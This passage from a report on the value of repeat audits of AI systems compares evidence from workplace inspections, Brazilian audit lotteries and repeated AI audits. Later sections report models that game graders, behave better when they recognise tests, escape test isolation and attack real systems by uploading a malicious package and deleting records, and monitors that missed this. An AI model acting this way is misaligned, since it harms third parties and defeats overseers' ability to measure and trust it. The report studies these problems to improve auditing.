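Regulators in other fields have repeatedly inspected the same factories and local governments for decades, and some have chosen part of their targets by lottery. The large study closest to the manhole finding is *The role of inspection sequence in compliance* (Ko, Mendeloff and Gray, 2010). It analysed 549,398 inspections of US manufacturing plants between 1972 and 2006 under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Inspectors cited 28% to 48% fewer violations at a plant's second inspection than at its first. After that, the number of violations fell much more slowly. Ko and colleagues allowed for differences in inspection type, industry, plant size and year, and the pattern held in all four periods they examined.

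This study measures the number of violations that inspectors found, not the number of injuries. In this report's terms for AI, violations correspond to faults and injuries correspond to incidents.

### What inspectors find when they return

The violations inspectors find on a visit show the state of the plant before that visit. The drop in violations from the first inspection to the second is therefore a sign of the first inspection's effect, and the second inspection's effect can be seen only at the third.

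Suppose inspectors find 10 violations on their first visit, 6 on the second and 5.5 on the third. The first inspection cut violations by 4, or 40%, and the second by 0.5, or 8%, so the second did less in both absolute and relative terms. The third figure is invented, but Ko and colleagues describe this pattern.

The 8% is probably too low, because the plant might have got worse without the second inspection. Ko and colleagues found that violations rose with each year since the previous inspection, by about 15% over five years. If the third visit came after five years with no other inspection, inspectors might have found 6.9 violations instead of 6. The 5.5 they did find is 20% below 6.9, which is still only half the reduction the first inspection achieved.

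The slow rise also suggests that the effect of a first inspection lasts. In the example, 3.1 of the 4 violations that the first inspection removed are still absent five years later. In the Manhattan simulation, an urgent manhole repair kept only about 8% of its effect after five years, although that figure came from the modellers' assumptions. If the plants' improvement lasts, a second inspection has less to restore. Ko and colleagues concluded that OSHA should probably give first inspections priority over repeat ones and lengthen the two-year minimum gap between planned inspections.

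*The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2021) summarises the other studies of violations, most of which agree. Gray and Jones found that inspectors cited about half as many violations at the second inspection as at the first, and that the number changed little afterwards. Weil found the same pattern in custom woodworking, but the order of inspections mattered much less in his study of projects by more than 2,000 large construction firms. This is possibly because a building site changes from week to week, so the faults found at the last inspection may no longer be the ones that matter. A frequently updated AI system might resemble a building site more than a factory, but that is only an analogy.

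The factory figures level off over repeated visits, which doesn't fit the model in which all faults are equally easy to find and the numbers fall by the same percentage each time. This suggests that some violations are much harder to find than others, that new ones keep appearing, or both.

Some direct evidence suggests that some violations are easier to find than others. In a 1984 study cited by Mendeloff and colleagues, a panel of inspectors estimated the chance that an inspection the day before an accident would have detected the violation involved. They put it at over 80% for missing machine guards, but at 20% to 50% for most other violations. These are judgments rather than test results, and inspectors may overrate their ability to detect violations.

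Selection affects the factory figures too, because OSHA was more likely to re-inspect plants that had many violations the first time. Comparing all first inspections with all second ones therefore understates the improvement, while following only the re-inspected plants may overstate it through regression to the mean.

Inspections also differ in how much of the workplace they cover. Mendeloff and colleagues report that 71% of planned inspections covered the whole workplace, compared with 10% of inspections after a complaint and 6% of follow-ups, in which inspectors check whether the employer has fixed earlier violations. A study that ignored these differences could find fewer violations at second inspections because inspectors had examined less of the workplace. Ko and colleagues controlled for the type of inspection, which should remove much of this problem.

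Employers seem to fix most of what OSHA cites. They must post the citation near the hazard and tell the agency when they have fixed it, and those who don't report back are prime candidates for a follow-up. Inspectors cited 942,193 violations between 1992 and 2012 and recorded only about 1 in 250 as a failure to fix an earlier one. This count must leave out some unrepaired hazards, because two experienced OSHA administrators said that inspectors sometimes choose another label that is easier to prove. Even so, the contrast with AI is large, since the Belfer Center paper found a documented company response to only 14% of significant findings.

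### Violations and injuries

A second inspection that finds few violations may still prevent injuries. Mendeloff and Gray (2003), in *The Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, tested whether inspections that led to a fine reduced the kinds of injury that safety rules cover. With help from OSHA staff, they sorted injuries into those that the rules addressed and those that they mostly did not. The effect was larger on the second group, contrary to what they expected. Overexertion injuries, which the rules did not address, fell by about 8%, while injuries from getting caught in machinery did not fall.

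Mendeloff and Gray concluded that a fine makes some employers more attentive to safety in general. If so, the number of violations is an incomplete measure of an inspection's effect. A second inspection could lead managers to take more care even if they had already fixed every visible hazard after the first.

Second inspections might also do harm. Reported injuries rose at workplaces where an inspection ended without a fine, compared with uninspected workplaces. Mendeloff and Gray suggest that a clean result may make managers relax. Because second inspections find fewer violations, more of them would presumably end without a fine. However, OSHA did not assign these results at random, so selection could also explain the rise.

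The same report contains a decline that is easy to confuse with diminishing returns. The researchers compared three periods, using two statistical models:

| Period | Injury reduction after an inspection with a fine, first model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–85 | 15% | 22% |
| 1987–91 | 8% | 15% |
| 1992–98 | 1% | 8% |

These figures cover the whole programme over time and do not follow individual plants from a first inspection to a second. The same decline could have happened if no plant had been inspected more than once. Mendeloff and Gray considered repeated inspections as a cause, along with outdated safety rules and better safety management by employers, but did not reach a firm conclusion. For 1992–98, they found clear effects only at workplaces with fewer than 100 workers, and suggested that inspections may work best where OSHA has visited less often. This is weak evidence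 about repetition, because small firms also tend to have fewer safety staff, which could also explain the result.

The two studies together are a reason not to use violations as a substitute for injuries. Ko and colleagues found the large drop in violations after a first inspection in every period, but the other study found that inspections with a fine reduced injuries by only 1% or 8% in the 1990s. The comparison is rough because the studies used different methods and samples. Still, an audit programme could report fewer faults each time while preventing hardly any incidents.

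### Studies that measured injuries

Studies of randomly assigned inspections give better evidence that inspections reduce injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar workplaces. Relative to the comparison group, the injury rate at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

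The study was not quite a randomised experiment. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a Department of Labor review that shares the study's title, explains that the researchers did not know which firms had been entered in the draw but not selected, so they had to find comparison firms by matching on industry and region. The two groups' injury rates had followed similar paths before the inspections, and the reviewers rated the causal evidence as moderate.

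The comparison firms had gone at least two years without an inspection, but some may have been inspected before that. The 9.4% is therefore the effect of one more random inspection on firms without a recent one, not the effect of a first inspection. The headline results do not separate firms by their number of earlier inspections.

A later federal study used true random assignment. Each year OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates in hazardous industries. Its local offices couldn't visit them all, so software picked some at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

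The result the researchers had specified in advance was weaker. According to Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, the draw covered 13,251 establishments. Those the software picked had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, or 4% fewer if the effect is attributed only to the 80% that OSHA inspected. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

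Part of the gap between 4% and 9% probably comes from later inspections of the comparison group. In the online appendix, Johnson and colleagues show that by the end of the third year after the draw, OSHA had inspected 78% of the selected workplaces and 24% of the others. Averaged over the four years, the share that had been inspected was about 50 percentage points higher in the selected group. Dividing the 3% by 0.5 gives an effect of about 6% per inspection. This crude correction still leaves a gap, so the 9% must also depend on the longer period or on other choices in the analysis.

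In this study, Johnson and colleagues knew whether each workplace had been inspected before, and used this as one of many variables to predict where inspections would do the most good. The lottery included workplaces with and without an earlier inspection, so researchers could in principle estimate the effects of first and later inspections separately. The headline results don't include this comparison, and it would probably be too imprecise to settle whether later inspections work as well as first ones.

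If half of the workplaces had been inspected before and another inspection had no effect on them, the other half would need a 6% reduction to produce the 3% average. The difference between the halves would be 6 percentage points, twice the average effect, but its standard error would also be twice as large, so the p-value would again be about 0.07. Even a complete loss of effect at the second inspection would therefore probably not be statistically significant at the usual threshold, despite thousands of workplaces in each half.

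The lottery also left out any workplace that had received a full safety inspection in the previous two years (three years from 2009 onward), so it excluded the closely spaced inspections for which saturation should matter most.

Even a much less effective second inspection could be worth its cost. Arnold Ventures puts OSHA's cost at about $3,400 per inspection, and Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury cost society about $53,500 in 2018 dollars. If a second inspection prevented a tenth as many injuries as the average inspection in their published estimate, it would prevent 0.24 injuries, worth about $12,800. This excludes employers' spending on repairs, and the benefit would be smaller under the lower estimate of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection.

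### How long the reduction in injuries lasts

Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same federal programme without using its lottery. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing workplaces just above the injury rate that put them on OSHA's main list with workplaces just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical, except that those above the line were more likely to be inspected.

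Crossing the line raised the chance of a planned inspection by 22.7 percentage points. To find the effect of an inspection, the researchers divided the change in injuries at the line by the change in inspections. They counted cases serious enough to keep someone off work or away from their normal duties, and estimated that an inspection prevented 1.8 of these per 100 full-time workers in the following calendar year, a reduction of about 20%.

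One and two years after that, Li and Singleton found no effect. They suggest that the benefit may be short-lived, which would favor frequent inspections. But their estimates for the later years were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. OSHA may also have inspected some of the workplaces below the line in the meantime, which would shrink the difference even if the benefit had lasted.

The violations data suggest lasting improvement, but this study suggests that the drop in injuries soon disappears. Both could be true if new machine guards stay in place for years while managers' extra attention wears off within months. In that case, the best time for a second inspection would depend on whether its purpose was to find hazards or to keep managers alert. The five-year reduction in the lottery study makes a very short effect less likely, but it is an average, so it doesn't show how the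 benefit changed from year to year.

Another federal trial, funded by the Department of Labor, covered 2,520 worksites between 2011 and 2014. In *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program*, Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) reported no statistically significant change in injuries or in compliance with safety rules. They warn that inspections may still have had a benefit, though it was unlikely to be larger than their confidence intervals allow. Because the effect of a single inspection is this uncertain, these studies are too imprecise to measure the difference between a first and a second.

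### Brazil's audit lotteries

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began using public lotteries to choose municipalities for audits of how they spent federal money. Each lottery gave a municipality an average 1.3% chance of an audit. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks checking accounts and visiting projects such as schools. By February 2015 they had completed 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

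Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%. They compared municipalities from the same lottery, some audited for the first time and others audited before. Because both audits were assigned at random, the two groups should have been equally corrupt to begin with. That makes this a much cleaner comparison than the factory data, although it still measures only the irregularities that auditors found, such as payments without receipts or contracts that went to the wrong firm.

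Fewer findings could also mean that mayors had learned to hide corruption. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that mayors with an earlier audit had not shifted to other kinds of corruption or moved spending to other sectors. A second audit also did not find less corruption when it covered the same sectors as the first. These checks can't rule out better concealment, but they make it less likely. An AI developer who knows which tests the auditors will repeat can hide problems more easily than these mayors, who could not predict which projects auditors would choose.

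The 8% reduction is the effect of the first audit, measured at the second. To measure what a second audit adds, researchers would have to compare municipalities on their third audit with others on their second. Of the 1,949 municipalities, 253 had two audits, 18 had three and one had four, so only 19 had a third. Avis and colleagues recorded only whether a municipality had been audited before, and their main results don't test whether further audits work less well.

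J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, gives a reduction of 12.7% where a mayor had several audits in one term. Like the overall 8%, this is the effect of an earlier audit, and it can be misread in the same way. It may be larger because the mayor who had been through the first audit was still in office.

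Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to mayors' fear of legal trouble. In the mathematical model in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, a mayor doesn't know how likely an audit is and learns from experience. The mayor starts with a belief equivalent to having seen *a* terms of office with an audit and *b* terms without one, so the expected chance of an audit in a term is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

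If *a* is 1 and *b* is 9, the expected chance is 10%. An audit raises *a* to 2 and the expected chance to 2/11, or 18%. A second audit in the next term raises it to 3/12, or 25%. The first audit therefore adds 8 percentage points and the second adds 7. If there is no audit in the term after the first one, the expected chance falls to 2/12, or 17%.

In the model, audits therefore have diminishing returns and their effects fade, even though auditors don't run out of faults to find. Each further rise in the expected chance of an audit also reduces corruption by less, which further weakens the second audit's effect. This pattern follows from the researchers' assumptions about how mayors learn, so it isn't evidence that second audits in Brazil were weaker. But it suggests another reason a second AI audit might have less effect, since a developer who already expects audits may not become much more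 careful after another one.

Mayors also learned from audits in other municipalities. Each audited neighbour was associated with 7.5% less corruption in municipalities with local AM radio, and 10.4% less in those with local television. Some municipalities in the comparison group had therefore already reacted to audits elsewhere, so the 8% probably understates the programme's effect.

Regular audits may work differently from random ones. Avis and colleagues describe a study of Puerto Rico by Bobonis and colleagues, in which audit reports released just before an election briefly reduced corruption. The reduction had disappeared by later rounds of audits, possibly because politicians could anticipate them.

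### Who chooses where inspectors go

An experiment with Indian factories came closer to testing the value of additional inspections. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants, and required it to assign the extra inspections at random. The plants' compliance with pollution limits improved only slightly.

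Although this looks like strongly diminishing returns, Duflo and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how the plants were chosen. The regulator normally picked its own targets and concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters. The extra inspections may have achieved little because too few of them went to the worst polluters, where an extra visit could still have worked well.

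To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a model of how the regulator uses its information. They estimated that half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the plants the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations with this model, inspections assigned by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment itself measured only the small effect of adding random inspections.

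An example shows how targeting could make this much difference. Suppose 10 out of 100 factories are very dirty, and an inspection cuts pollution by 10 tonnes at a dirty factory but by only 1 tonne at any other. If the regulator picks factories at random, the average cut per inspection is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 tonnes. If it knows enough to send half of its inspections to dirty factories, the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 tonnes, nearly three times as much.

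Targeting also changes the comparison between first and second inspections. Suppose a bad plant had 20 violations at its first inspection and has 12 now, while an average plant that has never been inspected has 8. Inspectors would find more violations at the bad plant, even on a second visit and after a 40% fall. Ko and colleagues' advice to favour first inspections makes sense for plants that look alike, but it is less convincing when the regulator has good reason to think that one plant is much worse than another.

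The Indian regulator seems to have made this kind of judgment. If it was trying to cut pollution as much as possible, as the model assumes, it must have expected a tenth visit to some plants to achieve more than a first visit that year to others. It might have been wrong, since Duflo and colleagues also found that it had poor information about pollution.

Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where their statistical model predicted the largest benefit. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. For AI, this simpler rule would mean auditing the systems with the most expected incidents, whether or not they had been audited before. But the workplace predictions relied on years of injury records, and few comparable records exist for AI systems.

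Choosing whom to inspect at random makes the effect of inspections easier to measure, but it gives up the benefit of sending inspectors where they are most needed. OSHA's programme combined the two approaches by listing dangerous workplaces and then choosing among them at random. The factory study is the only one in the table that follows workplaces from the first inspection to later ones. It is also the only one in which the regulator chose whom to inspect instead of using random selection or a fixed cutoff.

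| Field | Assignment | Outcome | First versus later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US factories (Ko and colleagues) | Regulator's choice and complaints | Violations found | 28–48% fewer at the second inspection, then a much slower decline |
| California workplaces (Levine and colleagues) | Random choice, matched comparison | Injuries | Not separated; 9.4% fewer overall |
| High-injury US workplaces (Johnson and colleagues) | Lottery | Serious injuries | Not separated; 9% fewer over five years |
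| High-injury US workplaces (Li and Singleton) | Injury-rate cutoff | Injuries causing absence or changed duties | Not separated; about 20% fewer in the following year only |
| US worksites (Peto and colleagues) | Random | Injuries and compliance | Not separated; no significant effect |
| Brazilian municipalities (Avis and colleagues) | Lottery | Corruption found | 8% less after a past audit; added effect of a second not measured |
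| Indian factories (Duflo and colleagues) | Extra inspections at random | Compliance with pollution limits | Small gain from extra inspections, probably because of poor targeting |

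## What happens between two audits of an AI model

Between inspections, a manhole's cables get a few years older, and workers may add another one. An AI system can change much more in the same time, because its developer can replace the model overnight, connect it to new tools or open it to new users. Some of these changes give the second auditors more to find, while others improve the second audit's results even though incidents continue.

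### Updates, tools and new uses

In the earlier example with 100 equal faults and a 60% detection probability, the first audit leaves 40 faults. If changes to the system then add *A* new ones, the second audit finds an average of

0.6 × (40 + *A*).

The second audit removes 24 faults if no new ones have appeared since the first. If 60 have appeared, it removes 60, as many as the first audit did. In absolute terms, the second audit therefore works as well as the first if the system gains as many faults as the first audit removed. But by the time of the second audit, the system is back to 100 faults, so users are no better off than they were before the first.

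The relative reduction is 60% in both cases. If some faults are harder to find than others, new faults raise the relative reduction too, because some of them are easy ones that no auditor has had a chance to find. In the mixed model, the first audit leaves 5 easy faults and 45 hard ones. Suppose updates add 25 of each, which brings the total back to 100. The second audit then finds 27 of the 30 easy faults and 7 of the 70 hard ones, or 34% of the total. That is more than the 18% it would have found without the new faults, but less than the 50% the first audit found, because the hard faults left over from the first audit make up much of the total.

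Today's models mostly change in discrete updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it. The frozen model learns nothing from its users, so an evaluation remains valid until the next update. The article's main concern is a model that keeps learning after release, which had not happened at scale with frontier models when the article appeared in January. Its example is a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses some requests. Users who object often turn out to have a good reason, so an assistant that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less. After six months, the first audit would no longer describe the model in use.

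A model that keeps learning could also lose the first audit's repairs. Its safety training is stored in the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) as everything else it knows, so new learning can overwrite it. The second auditors would then find old faults again. This is fading in the manhole model, and it makes a second audit more valuable.

The system can also change while the model stays the same. Neumann and Singh describe a company's mental health chatbot that receives the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed" from an employee. The system looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another AI service classifies this momentary stress as a crisis, which leads to a formal report. If the company connected the message database after the first audit, the auditors could not have found this fault. Neumann and Singh expect AI agents to make such combinations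 of components harder to follow, because an agent can choose its tools while it works. Auditors may therefore test a different combination from the one the next user gets.

New uses can raise the number of incidents without adding any faults. A model that sometimes confuses dates may cause no harm while people use it to plan holidays, but it could cause several incidents a year once a clinic uses it to schedule medication. If a second audit leads developers to fix this fault, it prevents incidents that the first audit could not have prevented.

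### One fix for every copy

When a developer fixes a model that runs on its own servers, the fix reaches every customer at once, unlike an electrician's repair to one manhole, which leaves the other 53,000 unchanged.

Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same model, and one fault in it causes 0.01 incidents a year at each of them, or 10 in total. If auditors at one business find the fault and the developer fixes it, their audit prevents 10 incidents a year. Auditors who then examine another business will find that fault already gone, so for faults in the shared model, that business's first audit is effectively a second one. The shared repair makes the first audit more valuable and leaves later audits fewer faults to find, except in a business's own filters, documents or tools.

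A bad update spreads just as quickly. If the next version brings the fault back, all 1,000 businesses have it again, and the next audit can prevent 10 incidents a year.

Some safeguards cover only some users. In 2024 the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch tested four AI models with questions about German state elections. Its report *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* says that Google's Gemini chatbot was extremely effective at blocking such questions when people used it in a browser. But the model did answer them through its application programming interface (API), which lets software developers' programs send it questions, and 45% to 60% of those answers were inaccurate. If a first audit had covered only the browser version, a second one through the API could have found many more faults, even if the model hadn't changed.

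### Tests that developers and models learn

A second audit that repeats the first one's tests is easy to prepare for. If the first report lists 200 questions that produced harmful answers, the developer can train the model on those questions until it answers them safely. The second audit then finds little, but the model may still give harmful answers to similar questions worded differently. People who read the second report may therefore believe the system is safer than it is.

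A model can also learn to aim for good scores from its examiners without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, the model attempts tasks and a grader, usually another program, scores the results. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the model's behavior is the same in both cases, so a good score doesn't show which it learned.

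In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate a model's concern for what its grader rewards from its concern for what its developer wants. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other set described the reverse. Both copies then worked on coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the model cared only about its developer's wishes, the copy that believed its developer valued honesty should have kept its promises more often.

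The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model. Both came from a training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The figures show how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

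The late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. It was not simply less honest, because when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early version did. Neither version is the o3 that OpenAI released, and the trend was weaker on some of the other tests, so the size of the effect in released models could be quite different.

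Suppose auditors report that a model breaks its promises, and the developer trains it to stop. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may teach the model only what graders reward in that kind of situation. The model would then pass a second audit that used the same test, but it might still break promises when it saw no sign of a grader. In that case, the detection probability for the fault would have fallen, but the fault would cause about as many incidents as before.

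A model that recognises only some tests can still distort a comparison between two audits. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of ordinary conversations but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the first auditors' tests, they measure a failure rate of 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.2%. If the model then changes and recognises 80% of the tests in the second audit, the measured rate is 2.8%. That is a fall of about two thirds, even though the model still misbehaves in 10% of ordinary conversations.

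Models sometimes recognise tests, including tests of whether they favour a grader over users. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to choose between what users wanted and what a grader wanted, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code users would prefer. Højmark and colleagues picked such examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common this is. They changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the question, partly because models can recognise such tests.

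Auditing more often doesn't necessarily help. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model that learns continuously may learn from frequent evaluations how to pass them. This problem is most likely when auditors re-run old tests. New tests reduce it for any kind of model, as long as the model can't tell that they are tests.

### Audits that cause incidents

An audit can itself cause harm. In 2026, several tests of AI models' hacking skills harmed real computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

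In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked passwords, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to its task, but stopped after identifying them as real.

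These were Anthropic's own pre-release tests rather than outside audits, although an outside partner built all four. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet while the institute was testing it. In that case the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also mentions OpenAI's July disclosure that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment.

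These incidents belong in any calculation of what an audit achieves. If *a* is the expected number of incidents an audit causes, its net saving is

Σ *r* × *d* × *f* × *b* − *a*.

In the earlier example of a coding assistant that deletes files, the first audit was expected to prevent 0.54 incidents a year. Suppose a second would prevent 0.2, and each audit has a 4% chance of causing one incident. The net reductions in the first year are then 0.50 and 0.16 incidents. Including the risk from the audits lowers the second audit's benefit from 37% of the first's to 32%, because the second prevents fewer incidents but carries the same risk. This calculation treats all incidents as equally bad, although some are worse than others.

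Nobody knows what *a* is for a typical audit. In its first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 test records in which it thought the model might have had internet access, and found six runs that attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. If the risk were the same for every run, an audit with 1,000 runs with possible internet access would have about a 4% chance of causing an incident. But four of the six runs involved the same test and the same company, so the risk must be concentrated in badly configured tests. Most audits don't involve hacking, so *a* should be close to zero for them.

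The risk that an audit itself causes harm may be lower the second time. Anthropic has since made its test environments more secure, and outside partners must meet new requirements before they can test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. A second audit in a safer environment could therefore have a larger net benefit than the first, even if it finds fewer faults. But the model may have become more capable in the meantime, and a more capable model can do more damage if something goes wrong.

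Testers also learned from the incidents what they had missed. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. It has now added one, so the next audit is more likely to detect this kind of fault than the first, which had almost no chance. Incidents between audits can improve later audits in the same way if someone investigates them and passes on the results.

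Anthropic tried the new exercise on several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30%. Additional safety training may explain part of the drop, since Anthropic has some evidence that it reduced one of the underlying problems, the models' habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. Part of the drop may also be regression to the mean. Anthropic designed the exercise to resemble the incident in which Mythos 5 had behaved worst, and that model was an outlier on related tests as well, so almost any other model would probably have done better.

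The 30% is also hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this exercise. The models in the example above behaved better when they recognised a test, but believing that nothing was real may have made the newer models behave worse, so auditors can't assume that test recognition always hides faults.

A second audit could miss the same fault again if it relies on interviews with the model or on automated monitors that read the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's monitors, which checks written reasoning for signs of recklessness, would have missed the incident because the reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated.

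Searching for incidents also affects the count. The earliest of the four cases happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while collecting records for an outside investigation. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. If a second audit prompts a similar search, the late discoveries could make the audit look less effective than it was, just as late reports to incident databases can.

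### AI systems that auditors tested more than once

Several groups have tested the same AI systems in two or more rounds, but none of the studies below counted incidents after both a first and a second audit. As with the factory inspections, measuring the second audit's effect would require a third round of testing.

The best-known case concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Their study, *Gender Shades*, showed that the software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same companies' products and added products from Amazon and Kairos. In the table below, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates.

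| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 points |

All three audited companies released new versions within about seven months, and their overall error rates fell by between 64% and 92%. The two unaudited companies, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the audited companies a year earlier, which suggests that the audit had an effect beyond the industry's general progress. However, neither Amazon nor Kairos was tested in 2017, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse start.

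Both audits used the same test, and the researchers didn't release its photographs in between. But their paper explained how to assemble a similar set, so the companies could have tuned their products to one. The scoring rule also affected the results. In its own version of the test, IBM counted only the guesses in which its software was at least 99% confident, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with 16.97% in the 2018 audit.

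*Saving Face* (2020) added a later round with Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Microsoft had been through both earlier audits and Amazon through one, and both companies had released new versions in response. Clarifai's gender classification had never been publicly audited, and it had notably larger gaps between groups. This fits the earlier evidence that a public audit helps, but Clarifai was the only unaudited company in the comparison. The test also covered more tasks, including guessing age and detecting smiles, so the results can't show whether Microsoft gained less from its second audit than from its first.

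The improvements did not reach the whole market. *Two-Face* (2021) noted that follow-up studies of face recognition systems still found disparities after the first audit, and that results varied with when researchers ran the tests. By then IBM had stopped developing face recognition. A product that no longer exists can't cause new incidents, so its withdrawal may be the largest effect an audit could have, but later tests can't measure it.

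The election tests by AlgorithmWatch came closer to a controlled before-and-after study. Researchers tested Microsoft Copilot, Gemini and two OpenAI models before elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September 2024, and reported their findings to the companies. They then looked for changes around the Brandenburg election three weeks later. Across both periods, they collected 598,717 responses to 817 prompts.

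Copilot's safeguards blocked about 35% of the election questions in August and about 80% after the report. The researchers saw no comparable response from the other companies. OpenAI's models gave inaccurate answers about as often as before, roughly 30% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 14% for GPT-4o. Gemini's rate rose from 45% to 60%. The other models are a useful comparison because an industry-wide improvement should have affected them too. But all the companies received the findings, so none of the models was unaudited. Gemini's rise also suggests that asking about a different election can change the results.

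Blocking more questions prevents wrong answers, but it also prevents correct ones. About 5% to 10% of the answers Copilot gave contained clear errors. If that share stayed the same, 100 questions would have produced 3 to 7 wrong answers in August, and 1 or 2 afterwards. Microsoft's usage data showed only a few thousand queries likely to be about the elections in the four days around each one. If users asked the same mix of questions as the researchers, the new safeguards prevented at most a few hundred wrong answers per election in those four days. A wrong answer leads to an incident only if a voter believes it and acts on it.

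In a similar American study, the scores improved even more. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google AI's in September and October 2025. It found none from either in January and February 2026. The second round covered three states instead of six and used different account settings. Google also changed its product during the study, often replacing written summaries with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses in the second round were such lists, which contain almost nothing that could be wrong. The comparison doesn't show that the first round of testing led to the improvement, as the companies may simply have released better models.

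The same study shows that a system's score can improve while its service gets worse. Before the change of format, 55.6% of Google AI's summaries mentioned the state's official election website, but none of its lists of links did afterwards. ChatGPT made no factual errors in the second round, but it left out some candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that eight months later, in October, about one in ten of ChatGPT's answers on voting logistics was wrong or outdated. The figure was one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. This audit took its questions from popular Google searches and covered a different set of elections, so ChatGPT's rise from 0% to 10% is very weak evidence that the system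 itself got worse.

That project also doesn't measure change from month to month. It collected more than 150,000 answers from seven products during the 2026 campaign, but its error rates come from an October sample. The questions changed during the project, which added Spanish versions in three states in September and planned new sets for the last week of the campaign and the period after the vote. The chatbots changed too. Over the whole period they cited social media slightly more than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media.

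### Yearly audits of large platforms

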